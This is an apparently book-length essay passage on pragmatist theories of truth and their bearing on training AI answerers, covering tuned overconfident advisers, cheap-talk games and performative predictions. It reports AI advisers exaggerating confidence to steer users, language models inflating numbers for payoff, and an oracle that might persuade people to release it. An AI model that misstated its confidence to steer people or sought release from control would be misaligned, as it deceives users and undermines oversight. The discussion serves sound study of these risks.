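When critics objected that errors are often satisfying, James replied that they had confused "indispensable" with "sufficient." A true belief has to satisfy, but it must also lead to the reality it is about. If that reality were taken away, James would call the remaining beliefs false "in spite of all their satisfactoriness," because "there can be no truth if there is nothing to be true about." In his view, the main usefulness of true ideas depends on their objects existing. The thought of a house, for example, leads a hungry walker to food only if there is a house. In the preface he also took back his remark that belief in the Absolute was true as far as its comfort went. He had meant it as a peace offering, and his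 opponents had "trampled the gift under foot."

This reply answers Russell's objection by agreeing with him about the lonely man. If there are no other people, his belief in them is false, however much it cheers him up. By this standard, the answer about the sleeping brother is also false, because he was in pain, and it would be false even if the nurses had written nothing down. Developers who adopted this standard would have to check answers against the facts as well as the asker's satisfaction, but only the check on the facts would separate true answers from false ones. Usefulness could still help them decide which questions to check first.

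James also replied to the objection that some truths are useless. He counted consistency as a form of satisfaction, alongside practical gain, and thought that people's greatest interest, after breathing freely, was in having what they think now fit with what they think at other times. In that sense the digits of √17 satisfy anyone who does the arithmetic. This broad sense preserves the claim that all truths satisfy, but it makes satisfaction much harder to measure, since hardly anyone who asked for the digits would notice or report the benefit of a correct ninth one.

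Schiller would not go as far as James on real objects. In a letter of April 1908, which Button quotes, he told James he could not see how the fact of Caesar's death could ever "transcend the evidence" for it. In his published answer to Stout, he argued that solipsism fits experience badly and that pragmatists would therefore reject it. Button replies that this predicts what pragmatists will say but doesn't show that they mean what the rest of us mean. James insisted that he and Schiller agreed, but Button thinks they did not, and that only James escapes the objection. For an answerer, the difference matters when the asker has no way to check. Training by Schiller's standard would then have nothing to correct, whereas by James's standard the answer about the brother is false whether or not his sister ever finds out.

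### Usefulness as the motive

James thought that Russell had mistaken the cause of a belief for its content. Russell wrote as though a pragmatist must first work out that a belief has good consequences and then believe it for that reason. James called this an "obvious absurdity." Good consequences are "the lurking motive inside of every truth-claim," he wrote, and the believer need not be aware of them. Calling a speech eloquent means that it has power over its audience, but that doesn't make it a speech about eloquence. In the same way, the belief that other people exist is still about other people, even if we call it true because it works.

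I'd be wrong to treat this as a mere evasion.

This disposes of Russell's argument about the two thoughts, because the pragmatist no longer says they are the same thought. Decades later, in his *History*, Russell was still objecting that "Hitler exists" doesn't mean that the effects of believing in Hitler are good. James had already answered that objection in 1909, and an article in The Harvard Crimson accuses Russell of distorting James to refute him quickly.

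Button finds a gap in the reply. It works when James talks about somebody else's belief, because "It is useful for Sigi to believe that other people exist" is a different claim from "other people exist," and James can accept the first without the second. But if James says that it is useful for *him* to believe in other people, he can't explain the difference between the two claims by pointing out that he and the believer are different people. Button thinks James needs his realism about objects to complete the reply.

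The reply describes a trained answerer rather well. Reward makes certain answers more common, but the answers aren't about the reward. "The last train leaves at 11:00" is about a train, even if the answerer gives it because it earned somebody $40. Like James considering other people's beliefs, developers can see that an answer is useful to the asker without believing it themselves, so they can reward useful falsehoods. The reply may well be right about where beliefs come from, but it gives no reason to expect them to be true.

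### True for the believer

Russell objected that, on the pragmatist's definition of truth, the belief that something exists may be true even when the thing does not exist. James called this a slander and replied that "true" always means true for some particular "trower," an old word for a believer. Suppose James tells a critic that he believes Shakespeare wrote the plays, and the critic is a pragmatist who believes Francis Bacon wrote them. As a pragmatist, the critic can see that James's opinion works for James and is "perfectly true" for him, while still believing that Shakespeare did not write the plays.

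James adds that anyone who calls an opinion true is committed to holding that its object, or sure signs of it, can be found and that nothing else they know contradicts it. These conditions are not very strict. A five-year-old who believes in Santa Claus finds presents under the tree and an empty plate where the cookies were, and knows nothing to the contrary. The late traveler finds her train still at the platform and decides that it is running late.

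A developer could easily turn this reply into a score by asking whether each answer works for the person who received it and fits with what that person already knows. But this standard would be the most dangerous of those James offers. A system that remembered its users could tell one that Shakespeare wrote the plays and another that Bacon did, and get a perfect score from both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Huw Price argues that people need a shared idea of truth to give their disagreements "friction." Without it, two people with sincere, well-supported opinions would have nothing to settle.

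### The long run

James also relied on time to correct mistakes. Answering two German critics, Heinrich Rickert and Hugo Münsterberg, he defined absolute truth as the set of opinions on which everyone would converge in the long run of experience. Future agreement might still be wrong, but he thought it would "probably contain more of truth than any one's opinion now." Opinions would survive by holding up against experience, which nobody can resist for long, rather than by majority vote, and people who compared their opinions would converge sooner.

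This works well for Santa Claus, since children grow up and talk to one another. It also works for the late traveler, if she ever reads the timetable. Developers can approximate it by rating answers after their consequences are known. But it fails for the lonely man, because the solipsist and his opponent will always expect the same experiences, so no experience will ever force either to change his mind.

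It also has trouble with facts that have left no evidence. Donaldson's example is whether Richard III killed the princes in the Tower. If all the relevant evidence is gone, opinion may never converge on either answer, and it seems to follow that neither is true. James discussed such cases in a dialogue at the end of his book. His pragmatist says there is a truth about events that nobody will ever know about, meaning that the event already limits what anyone who did come to know it could believe. That view is sensible, but like Russell's, it makes the truth of a belief depend on the event. It gives a developer no way to score answers about such events, because nobody will ever find out what happened.

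### The automatic sweetheart

James came closest to Russell's lonely man in a footnote. In *Pragmatism* he had said that "God" and "matter" mean the same thing as long as no different future consequences follow from them. He first made the argument in a lecture in California and saw a flaw in it as soon as he finished speaking.

James saw the flaw when he imagined an "automatic sweetheart," a body without a soul that laughs, talks, blushes and nurses him exactly as a woman with a soul would. Nobody would think her a full equivalent, he says, because "our egoism craves above all things inward sympathy and recognition." People value kind treatment mostly as a sign of the feeling they believe is behind it. So belief in the automatic sweetheart "would not work," and for the same reason belief in a universe of mere matter would not work as well as belief in God.

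"Would not work" can be read in two ways. James may just mean that people would hate to believe it. In that case the footnote helps Russell. If a man's sweetheart really is an automaton, the unwelcome belief is true even though it does not work, and the pleasant belief that she loves him is a useful falsehood. His case has the same pattern as the lonely man's. Being told that she loves him is worth 10 whether or not she does. Her really loving him is worth 100, but no answer can affect whether she does.

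Button reads the footnote differently. In a letter to Schiller in October 1907, James wrote that we want to be sure a sweetheart's caresses are "*meant* and *felt*." On this reading, the man wants something beyond all his own experience, so the claim that she has a mind must be about her, not about how she treats him. Button argues that James should then have withdrawn more than he did. In his 1909 preface, James still reduces the question of God's existence to whether the world holds "promise," and by the standard of the footnote that leaves out the divine person whom believers have in mind.

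Button's reading is the better one, I think, since the first would have James admit that the belief works only by deceiving people.

It also leaves developers with a hard case when the asker wants to know whether the answerer itself cares about him. If no decision of his depends on the reply, "yes" comforts him and does him no harm, so it scores higher on payoffs whether or not it is true. There were at least nurses' notes to consult about the brother's last hours. Here outward behavior is all anyone can observe, and James's point was that it doesn't settle the question.

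### Later pragmatists

Most later pragmatists stopped trying to define truth as usefulness. Cheryl Misak, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes, thinks looking for a definition is pointless. She instead offers a "pragmatic elucidation," an account of what people commit themselves to when they call something true. They become obliged to say what follows from the claim, how one could check it, and what reasons support it. For her, a true belief is one that would withstand doubt if people inquired as far as they fruitfully could.

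Belief in Santa Claus fails that test, and so does the answer that the brother was asleep, since anyone who inquired would read the notes. Misak accepts the drawback that nobody can ever be certain a belief has passed. Her account therefore doesn't supply a number to train on, but it does suggest checks that developers could apply to an answer, such as whether the answerer can give reasons for it that survive further questions.

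Hasok Chang's 2022 defense stays closer to James. He holds that a claim is true insofar as people can rely on it to carry out "operationally coherent" activities, roughly those whose parts fit together to achieve their aim. Truth then comes in degrees, so the belief that the last train leaves at 11:00 might be slightly true, since it gets one habitually late woman home. It would be much less true than the belief that the train leaves at 11:10, which also works for leaving restaurants, meeting friends off the train and writing timetables. Chang denies that this makes truth a matter of what suits us, because on his view ideas are constrained by experience and realities. Like James's first reply, his account relies on the facts to distinguish true beliefs from false ones.

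In *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990), Stephen Stich gave up the claim that useful beliefs are true but kept the advice to seek useful ones. To call a belief true, he argued, we need a way of matching brain states with claims about the world. Our intuitions favor one way, but there are many others, and under each a different set of beliefs would be "true." Stich saw no reason to value for its own sake the set our intuitions happen to pick out. He thought we should judge ways of thinking by how well they get us what we do value.

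Stich also argued that true beliefs are not always the best means to those things. In his example, Harry correctly believes that his flight leaves at 7:45, catches it, and dies when it crashes. If he had believed that it left an hour later, he would have missed it and lived. As with the walker's path without a house, the false belief does better only by luck, and over all his flights Harry does best by believing the right departure time. The example shows that a true belief can lead to a bad outcome through bad luck, which James's critics and defenders both accept, but it doesn't give us a better policy than believing the truth. This doesn't answer Stich's deeper argument that we have no reason to value truth for its own sake. That argument matters most in cases like the brother's, where the truth has no practical use and the only reason to tell it is that the sister asked for it.

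If useful falsehoods were common and predictable, evolution should have equipped people with many of them, since natural selection favors whatever helps an animal survive and reproduce. In *The Evolution of Misbelief* (2009), the psychologist Ryan McKay and the philosopher Daniel Dennett looked for such cases. They excluded false beliefs that help only by luck, as Harry's would have, and errors that are side effects of a mind with limited time and information.

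Their most useful distinction is between a false belief and a cautious policy. Someone who jumps back from every curved stick avoids snakebites, but he doesn't have to believe that every stick is a snake, only that a small chance of a snake is worth a jump. Similarly, the starving walker can decide that a 40 percent chance of finding a house is worth setting off for, so exaggerating the chance wouldn't help him.

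McKay and Dennett concluded that only positive illusions qualified among the candidates they examined. These are the mildly inflated views that many people hold of their abilities, their control over events and their prospects. Nozick's overoptimistic patients are an example. Such beliefs can help by keeping people healthy or making them try harder, so they break the condition that a belief matters only through well-chosen action, and sometimes the condition that it doesn't change the fact it is about. The finding is reassuring for James because it leaves so few exceptions, but those exceptions concern questions people often ask about how good they are at something and how likely they are to succeed.

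## Exaggerated confidence that improved people's decisions

If the starving walker sets off whenever the true chance of finding a house is worth taking, he gains nothing from an exaggerated one. People often treat good advice less sensibly. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tuned an adviser's stated confidence to make the final answers of the people it advised as accurate as possible. This made the adviser overconfident, and people's answers improved.

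### Tuning an adviser to its users

Participants worked on one of four tasks, each with 32 questions with two possible answers. They judged which of two periods a painting came from, which of two American cities a photograph showed, whether a Reddit comment was sarcastic, or which of two income levels a person had, given details such as age and education. They answered by moving a pointer along a scale, closer to one end the surer they felt of that answer. A marker then showed the adviser's answer and confidence on the same scale, and they could move the pointer again. Their bonus rose with their confidence in right answers and fell with their confidence in wrong ones.

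The adviser stood in for an AI model. Its answer to each question was the average answer of an earlier group who had worked without help, so its confidence tended to be higher on easy questions. It was roughly calibrated, with a typical gap of about 7 points between its stated confidence and its accuracy. Vodrahalli and colleagues told participants that the adviser was right about 80 percent of the time, but not whether it was right on any particular question.

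The advice helped the 246 people in a first round, but they used it only partly, changing their response after seeing it about half the time, from 35 percent on sarcasm to 56 percent on cities.

| Task | People alone | People after calibrated advice | Adviser alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 63.7% | 75.5% | 90.1% |
| Cities | 70.7% | 77.1% | 87.5% |
| Sarcasm | 72.7% | 76.1% | 78.1% |
| Census | 70.1% | 73.6% | 78.1% |

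Anyone who had copied the adviser's answers about paintings would have scored 90 percent. On sarcasm, copying would have raised people's scores by only 2 points.

Vodrahalli and colleagues used these records to train two small neural networks that imitate the users. One predicts whether a person will respond to the advice, and the other predicts how far the pointer will move. They then searched for the way of stating confidence that gave the simulated users the best final answers. If *c* is the adviser's original confidence in its answer and *L* = ln(*c*/(1 − *c*)), the confidence it shows is

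1 / (1 + exp(−α*L* − β)).

With α = 1 and β = 0, this is just *c*. Changing α stretches or shrinks the confidence, and β sets its minimum. With β = 1, for example, the adviser never shows less than 73 percent. Neither parameter can change which answer the adviser recommends. The search settled on a large β, which makes the adviser sound fairly sure even when it only slightly favors one answer.

### The gains, and how far to trust them

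In the main test, 50 people in the US did each task and were randomly shown either the original confidence or the tuned one. With the tuned version, accuracy and confidence in the right answer rose on nearly every task, and most on art and cities, where the adviser was best. Vodrahalli and colleagues then tried the same formula, without refitting it, on people in the UK. Final accuracy was 8.5 points higher on art, 1.7 points higher on cities and 5.2 points higher overall.

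With about 25 people in each group, the 1.7 points could easily be due to chance, but the gain in accuracy is statistically significant for the two countries together (p = 0.009). The gain in confidence is much clearer but means less, because the measure counts confidence in right answers as positive and in wrong answers as negative. People who are usually right can therefore raise their score just by being surer of everything.

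In a smaller test on the art task, with 100 people, the exact confidence number mattered little as long as the advice sounded confident. Some participants saw an adviser that stated the same high confidence for every answer. Adjusted for people's first answers, the gain in accuracy was 29.1 points with this adviser, 28.5 with the tuned adviser and 19.0 with the original one. However, an adviser that always states the same confidence gives people no hint of which answers to doubt.

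Vodrahalli and colleagues raise the ethical question themselves and concede that "in our experiments, the AI can mislead the user." They write that the method is not currently suitable for practical use, though they later argue that it could be with an accurate enough model of how people behave. They also note that the adviser was generally better than the people it advised, that none of the tasks called for experts such as doctors, and that the study treated each person's behavior as fixed, although people may adapt to an adviser they use for a long time.

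### A lie that cancels a mistake

The experiment meets three of the four conditions under which true answers are more useful than false ones. A painting's period doesn't depend on what anyone says about it, participants had little to gain from a belief except the bonus, and the bonus depended on the right answer. It doesn't meet the fourth condition, that people act well on what they hear, because participants gave good advice too little weight.

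Exaggerated confidence can make up for a walker's excessive caution, much as a false departure time makes up for the late traveler's lateness. With his usual payoffs, the walker should set off whenever the chance of a house is above 1/3, but suppose he moves only when the answerer states 0.8 or more. If the answerer truthfully reports 0.7, he stays in the woods with a payoff of 0, whereas a false report of 0.85 sends him down the path, where his expected payoff is 5.5.

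Vodrahalli and colleagues analyze a similar case in theory. A person might follow the adviser only when its stated confidence beats their own by more than 10 points. If the person is 70 percent sure of one answer and the adviser is rightly 75 percent sure of the other, the adviser has to claim a little over 80 percent to have any effect. The best policy is to exaggerate just enough to persuade the person, but not to exaggerate when the adviser is close to a coin toss, since following it then does more harm than good. For users with other biases, understating can be better, so an adviser tuned on timid people would give bad advice to trusting ones.

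### When the asker learns to discount

The cautious walker gets the 5.5 only if he believes the reported 0.85. Once he works out that the answerer adds 0.15, he subtracts it, gets 0.7 and stays where he is. The answerer could move him again by saying 0.95, but only until he learns to subtract 0.25. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so the answerer soon can't exaggerate any further, and a path with a 0.7 chance then gets the same report as a certain one.

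Economists call this kind of exchange cheap talk, meaning messages that can be sent without expense or penalty and that the listener can't check. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analyzed a sender who knows a fact and a receiver who acts on the sender's message, knowing that the two want similar but not identical things. They showed that the sender reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in, and that messages can be more informative when the sender's and receiver's interests are closer.

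Suppose an adviser knows the probability of some event, and every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely to come up. The asker wants to believe the true number, but the adviser wants the asker to believe a number 0.12 higher. Exact reports can't last, because the adviser would inflate any number that the asker took literally. At best, the adviser can say "low" for probabilities below 0.26 and "high" for the rest. The asker then believes 0.13 or 0.63, the middles of the two ranges. At exactly 0.26, the adviser would like the asker to believe 0.38, which is equally far from both, so the adviser has no reason to misreport there. The asker's beliefs are right on average, so the adviser's bias doesn't raise them overall and only makes them less precise. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, call the incentive to deceive in this model "self-defeating."

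The cautious walker can do even worse. Suppose he asks about many paths, whose true chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The answerer says 0.85 whenever the true chance is above 1/3 and reports lower chances honestly.

| What the walker hears and knows | Average payoff per path |
|---|---|
| Honest reports | 1.7 |
| Tuned reports, which he believes | 3.3 |
| Tuned reports, and he knows the policy | 0 |

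Once he knows the policy, he can infer from a report of 0.85 only that the chance is somewhere between 1/3 and 1, or 2/3 on average. That is below the 0.8 he requires, so he never sets off, even when the path is certain to lead to a house. The exaggeration nearly doubles his payoff while he believes it, but once he knows about it he does worse than he would have with honest reports.

Some askers will see through the exaggeration and others won't. Kartik and colleagues studied such mixed audiences with financial analysts in mind, whose overoptimistic stock recommendations deceive only some investors. In their model, the sender inflates the message until the average response is what the sender wants. If half the askers discount fully and half believe every word, an adviser who wants beliefs to be 0.12 too high on average has to exaggerate by 0.24. The askers who discount end up with the right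 number, and the trusting ones end up 0.24 too high, twice what the adviser wanted.

Language models placed in Crawford and Sobel's game exaggerate much more crudely. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, a number between 0 and 1 and a payoff for getting the listener to act as if it were somewhat higher. In the ordinary versions of the game, the models mostly announced the true number plus the extra amount they wanted. A listener can subtract that amount, so the researchers conclude that the sender gains nothing by exaggerating. But their listener was a formula that they had fitted to messages paired with the true numbers. A listener who never learns the true numbers can't work out how much to subtract.

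### Whether people learn to discount

People can quickly learn when to trust an overconfident AI if they are told after each answer whether it was right. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 people to judge 50 times whether an AI was right, based only on its stated confidence, and told them the result each time. At first, people working with an overconfident AI judged correctly 55 percent of the time and accepted 62 percent of its wrong answers. In the last ten rounds, they judged correctly 87 percent of the time and accepted 19 percent of the wrong answers. People learned much less well with an AI that was most confident when it was wrong, and 44 percent of that group never learned to interpret its confidence.

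People hardly learn which AI models to trust without feedback. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with a language model that the researchers had told to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they went along with a consistently helpful model 67 percent of the time and a consistently unhelpful one 21 percent of the time. When they weren't told the correct answer, they went along with the helpful model 38 percent of the time and the unhelpful one 48 percent.

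Participants in the 2022 experiment got no feedback on individual questions, so they had little chance to notice that the adviser was exaggerating. The experiment therefore shows only the gains from a first encounter with such an adviser. How often people get feedback also depends on the kind of question. The walker finds out about the house within the hour, while someone who takes career advice may never learn how the alternative would have gone.

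Askers who notice the exaggeration may also stop trusting the adviser altogether, instead of subtracting the right amount from its stated confidence. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) found that as few as five confidently wrong predictions lowered people's trust, and that the loss persisted over later rounds and made the collaboration less effective. An adviser that says 0.85 when it means 0.7 will be wrong 30 percent of the time, twice as often as an honest one that says 0.85.

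### Has the result held?

An experiment with a similar task found the opposite. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, had 126 people match photographs to cities with help from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time. Its stated confidence averaged 60, 70 or 80 percent, depending on the group. The well-calibrated AI raised people's accuracy by 11.9 points, compared with only 7.2 for the overconfident one. As in the 2022 study, people followed the overconfident AI more often, including when it was wrong. Only 26 percent of them noticed that it was overconfident.

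In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told participants about the miscalibration and gave them feedback. Most then recognized the overconfidence and accepted wrong advice less often, but they also rejected correct advice more often, and their results were no better overall.

The adviser's accuracy probably explains much of the difference. Getting people to defer more helps when the adviser is much more accurate than they are, and helps less as the gap narrows. In Vodrahalli and colleagues' own simulations, the tuned confidence added 3.1 points to people's accuracy when the adviser was right 85 percent of the time, but only 0.7 when it was right 75 percent of the time.

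An adviser that is both very accurate and calibrated has little room to exaggerate. In one recent experiment, an image classifier with 94 percent accuracy, once calibrated, gave a probability of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1 for over 80 percent of images. Exaggeration can help most when the AI is unsure of its answer but still clearly better than the person, and such cases should become rarer as models improve.

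The 2022 result also depends on people using advice too little, and people who talk to a chatbot may rely on its advice too much. In another of Jones and colleagues' experiments, participants went along with language models 83 percent of the time and with human advisers 65 percent of the time. Tuning a chatbot to users like these could well lead it to understate its confidence.

Today's language models may already sound too sure without any tuning of this kind. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, which stated 88 percent confidence on average and were right 79 percent of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models are more confident in an answer when it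 appears as their own than when it appears as the user's. The 2022 method has to start with a calibrated adviser, because otherwise nobody knows how far the tuned number is from the truth.

Wording matters as well as numbers. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, found that GPT-4o was wrong in about 15 percent of the answers it worded as nearly certain. It hedged more in Japanese than in English, but bilingual readers also took Japanese hedges less seriously, which canceled out the benefit. They seem to have been allowing for a local habit of speech, as the walker learns to do with an answerer that always adds 0.15.

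Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) still treat the 2022 finding as real, but they draw a different lesson from it. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, they cite it alongside a study by Cao and colleagues in which showing confidence scores helped people whether or not the scores were calibrated. They take the two studies as evidence that ordinary calibration isn't enough to make advice useful, and point to an explanation that doesn't involve lying. People often know things that the AI doesn't, so a confidence score that is right on average over all cases can be wrong for the cases in which a particular person has doubts.

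### Keeping the number true

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested a repair based on that explanation. In their card game, 703 people guessed the color of a card drawn from a pile after seeing some of the pile and getting an AI's calibrated probability. The researchers then adjusted the AI's probabilities so that they were also better calibrated within each group of cases where people had felt similarly sure. For example, when an AI says 0.7, the true chance might be 0.8 if the person leans the same way and 0.6 if not. Stating 0.8 or 0.6 accordingly gives the person more information without exaggerating. With the adjusted probabilities, people made the best guess about 2 percentage points more often, a modest gain that didn't depend on keeping anything from them.

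Another approach is to change people's confidence in their own judgment. In *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), people whose self-confidence better matched their record made more rational use of the AI's stated confidence, though their final accuracy did not improve significantly. *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025) proposes influencing self-confidence to reduce both too much and too little reliance on AI. This is honest only if it brings people's confidence closer to their real accuracy. Making a good judge doubt herself so that she defers to the AI would repeat the 2022 method, except that the false belief would be about her ability rather than the painting.

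Teaching is a harder case, because a misleading number can leave people with truer beliefs. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reports the experiment with the 94 percent accurate classifier, in which 300 novices learned to judge whether pictures of white blood cells showed a sign of cancer. Some saw the classifier's calibrated probabilities, some saw understated ones, and some saw only its verdicts. When they later worked alone, only those who had seen the understated probabilities had become better calibrated, and their calibration error had fallen by about a third. They had become less sure in general but had not learned which cells were difficult. The researchers say this does not justify covert misreporting. They want the true probability to stay available and any altered signal to be explicit, which leaves open whether an understatement would teach as well if learners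 knew about it.

The simplest honest way to help the cautious walker is to tell him both that seven in ten such paths lead to a house and that, for a man in his position, any chance better than one in three is worth trying. The second statement corrects his threshold directly, and finding out why the answerer included it gives him no reason to discount the first. The answerer needs to know that he is starving, since the same advice would be wrong for the hiker with three days' food. Some walkers will hear both facts and still refuse to take a path unless its chance of leading to a house is at least 0.8. For them, a false estimate of 0.85 remains more useful than the true 0.7 for as long as they believe it.

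## The climber's leap and the profit forecast: answers that make themselves true

An exaggerated answer of 0.85 gets the cautious walker moving, but it doesn't affect whether there is a house at the end of the path. Other answers change the fact they are about, which breaks one of the four conditions in the proof about the walker. James wrote about such cases years before he lectured on pragmatism, and he thought they sometimes justified believing without evidence.

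In "The Sentiment of Rationality," James imagines that he has climbed into a spot in the Alps that he can escape only by a terrible leap. He has never tried anything like it, so he has no evidence that he can do it. If he is confident, he makes a jump he otherwise might not. If he has just read the mathematician W. K. Clifford, who called it a sin to believe anything without scientific evidence, he hesitates until he is exhausted, jumps in despair and falls. James writes, "Believe, and you shall be right, for you shall save yourself," and adds that the doubter will be right too, because he will die. Lee's *Self-Verifying Beliefs* quotes the passage as an example of a belief that makes itself true.

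James generalized the point in "The Will to Believe," a lecture of 1896. Where "faith in a fact can help create the fact," he said, only an insane logic would forbid a person to believe ahead of the evidence. A man who assumes that a new acquaintance likes him, and behaves warmly, will often turn out to be right, but if he waits for proof, it will often never come. A few robbers can loot a whole train because they count on each other and the passengers don't. James didn't extend the argument to the movements of the stars or the events of the past. These don't depend on what he wishes, he wrote, so his wishes can only cloud his judgment about them. The same is true of the lost walker's house, which is there or not regardless of what the walker believes.

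### A chance that depends on the answer

Suppose the climber asks an answerer for his chance of making the leap and believes what he hears. In James's telling, belief decides whether he makes it, but confidence more often just improves his chances. For example, if the answerer states a chance of *q*, the real chance might become 0.2 + 0.6*q*. A climber told he has no chance would then make the leap two times in ten, and one told he is certain to make it would do so eight times in ten.

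An answer is accurate only if *q* = 0.2 + 0.6*q*, which gives *q* = 0.5. The most useful answer is "certain," which is false because it raises the chance of survival only to 0.8. Of every ten climbers who hear it, two fall, but three survive who would have died had they heard the accurate answer. A false report could only lead the walker to a worse action, whereas here the report also sets the probability, so the answerer can raise the payoff by changing the fact.

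A climber who knows the formula loses this benefit. When he hears "certain," he works out that his real chance is 0.8. But if he believes 0.8, his chance is only 0.68, and if he believes 0.68, it is about 0.61. Wherever he starts, this reasoning takes him to 0.5, the only number that is still correct when he believes it.

James was also careful to make the leap the only way out. Suppose a rescue party had a 0.9 chance of reaching the climber. Telling him the leap was certain to succeed would persuade him to jump, with a 0.8 chance of making it. If he were told 0.5, he would stay put and wait for the rescue party. An answerer that encourages boldness therefore needs to know what else the asker could do.

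### Two accurate answers

When James says that believer and doubter will both be right, he describes a question with two accurate answers. Suppose that a climber who hears that his chance of making the leap is below even becomes so frightened that it drops to 0.2, while one who hears an even chance or better is steadied and has a 0.9 chance. An answerer that tells every climber 0.2 is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that tells every climber 0.9, but seven more of every ten climbers survive if they hear 0.9.

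Accuracy can't settle whether the climber should believe he can make the leap, because either answer would make itself true. The benefit to the climber settles it easily. James wrote that the only difference between believing and doubting was that believing was greatly to the climber's advantage. The case for usefulness as a standard is strongest in situations like this, because the more useful answer is also true.

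Choosing between accurate answers is harder when the choice affects many people. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent are all accurate, because each one frightens just enough depositors to make that probability correct. Almost everybody would choose 10 percent, but the choice is less simple in the stock market. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, describe an oracle so trusted that shares rise when it predicts a rise and fall when it predicts a fall. A rise benefits people who own shares and hurts people who are about to buy them. Rubi and Johannes point out that asking the oracle to choose the better future for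 humanity would bring back the problem of specifying good goals, which people had hoped oracles would avoid.

They also mention real betting markets on whether a named person will find a partner. A high probability suggests the person is desirable and a low one suggests a hidden flaw, so either could affect who contacts them. This is James's example of the new acquaintance, except that the faith comes from strangers.

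### Forecasting profits

Machine-learning researchers call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In a small experiment in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) trained a neural network to make such predictions about the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees the forecast, the first company earns 25, the second 24, and so on down to 0. If the public sees it, investors and customers react, and each company earns 70 percent of what it would have earned otherwise plus 60 percent of the forecast.

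Take the company that would earn 6 if nobody saw a forecast.

| Published forecast | Profit that follows | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| 7.8 | 8.88 | 1.08 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 | 0 |
| 100 | 64.2 | 35.8 |

The forecast of 6 was correct until people read it. Raising it to 7.8 doesn't fix the error, because that raises the profit too. Only a published forecast of 10.5 is accurate, since 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. For every company in the experiment, the accurate published forecast is 1.75 times the unseen profit.

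If the developers used the profit itself as the reward, training would not favor the accurate forecast of 10.5. Each extra point of forecast adds 0.6 to the profit, so a forecast of 100 would earn more reward than 10.5, and 1,000 would earn more than 100. A profit forecast also has no upper limit, whereas the climber's answerer could go no higher than "certain." Training would reward the answerer for inflating its forecasts until investors stopped believing them. Real investors presumably would at some point, but the formula leaves that out.

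An answerer rewarded for accuracy on published forecasts would learn to say 10.5. That forecast would be true, but making it would add 4.5 to what the company would have earned. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking an oracle about outcomes it can make likely just by naming them, because then it is "not so much describing the outcome, but determining it." They were concerned with a worse danger. They deliberately assumed an oracle so capable that at least one of its possible answers would persuade people to release it from their control, and they wanted to give it no reason to look for that answer.

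### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Their remedy is the counterfactual oracle, which gets a reward only for answers that nobody reads. After it answers, a random process occasionally hides the answer. An automatic system then waits for the outcome and scores the hidden answer against it with a proper scoring rule. The rest of the time, the oracle gets a reward of zero and is switched off before people read its answer. The reward can be written *R* = *I* · *S*(*F*, *o*), where *o* is the answer, *F* is the quantity it predicts, *S* is the score, and *I* is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if people read it.

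An oracle that maximizes this reward gains nothing by influencing readers, because the reward is zero whenever anyone reads its answer. Its best answer is the outcome it predicts if nobody reads the answer. For the company in the table, that is 6.

The network learned only from the hidden cases, and its error went to zero there but not in the cases where the public saw the forecast. Under the formula, when a fully trained oracle publicly forecasts a profit of 6, the company earns 7.8, and when it forecasts 25, the company earns 32.5. The profit is always 30 percent above the public forecast. An investor who knew this could multiply the forecast by 1.3, but outside a toy experiment nobody knows how strongly the public will react.

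So the method gives up accuracy in exactly the cases where people use its answers, and it gives up good influence along with bad. Suppose a climber who hears nothing has a 0.4 chance of making the leap. The counterfactual oracle tells him 0.4, and under the earlier formula his chance becomes 0.44. Hearing the accurate figure, 0.5, would have been better for him, and hearing "certain" would have been better still.

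Training is also slow and discards a lot of information, because the oracle learns only from the rare hidden cases. Each hidden question must have an outcome that an automatic system can measure. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle's answer is informative only if doctors test the treatment in the cases where they never see the answer.

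Users must also resist repeating a question whose answer was hidden. If they put it to another oracle, they will read that oracle's answer and act on it, and the first oracle can take this into account. Rubi and Johannes think users would find this restraint hard, since they want answers to all their questions and can repeat one in different words without noticing.

Using several counterfactual oracles at once can undo the protection. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each have one and ask about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts as though nobody will read its own answer, but takes into account that people will read the other's. Suppose two oracles forecast the profit of the company that would earn 6, and the company reacts to whichever forecast people see. Under the profit formula, if one oracle forecasts 6, the other should forecast 7.8, and the first should then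 forecast 8.88. They agree only when both forecast 10.5, the self-fulfilling forecast that the design was meant to exclude.

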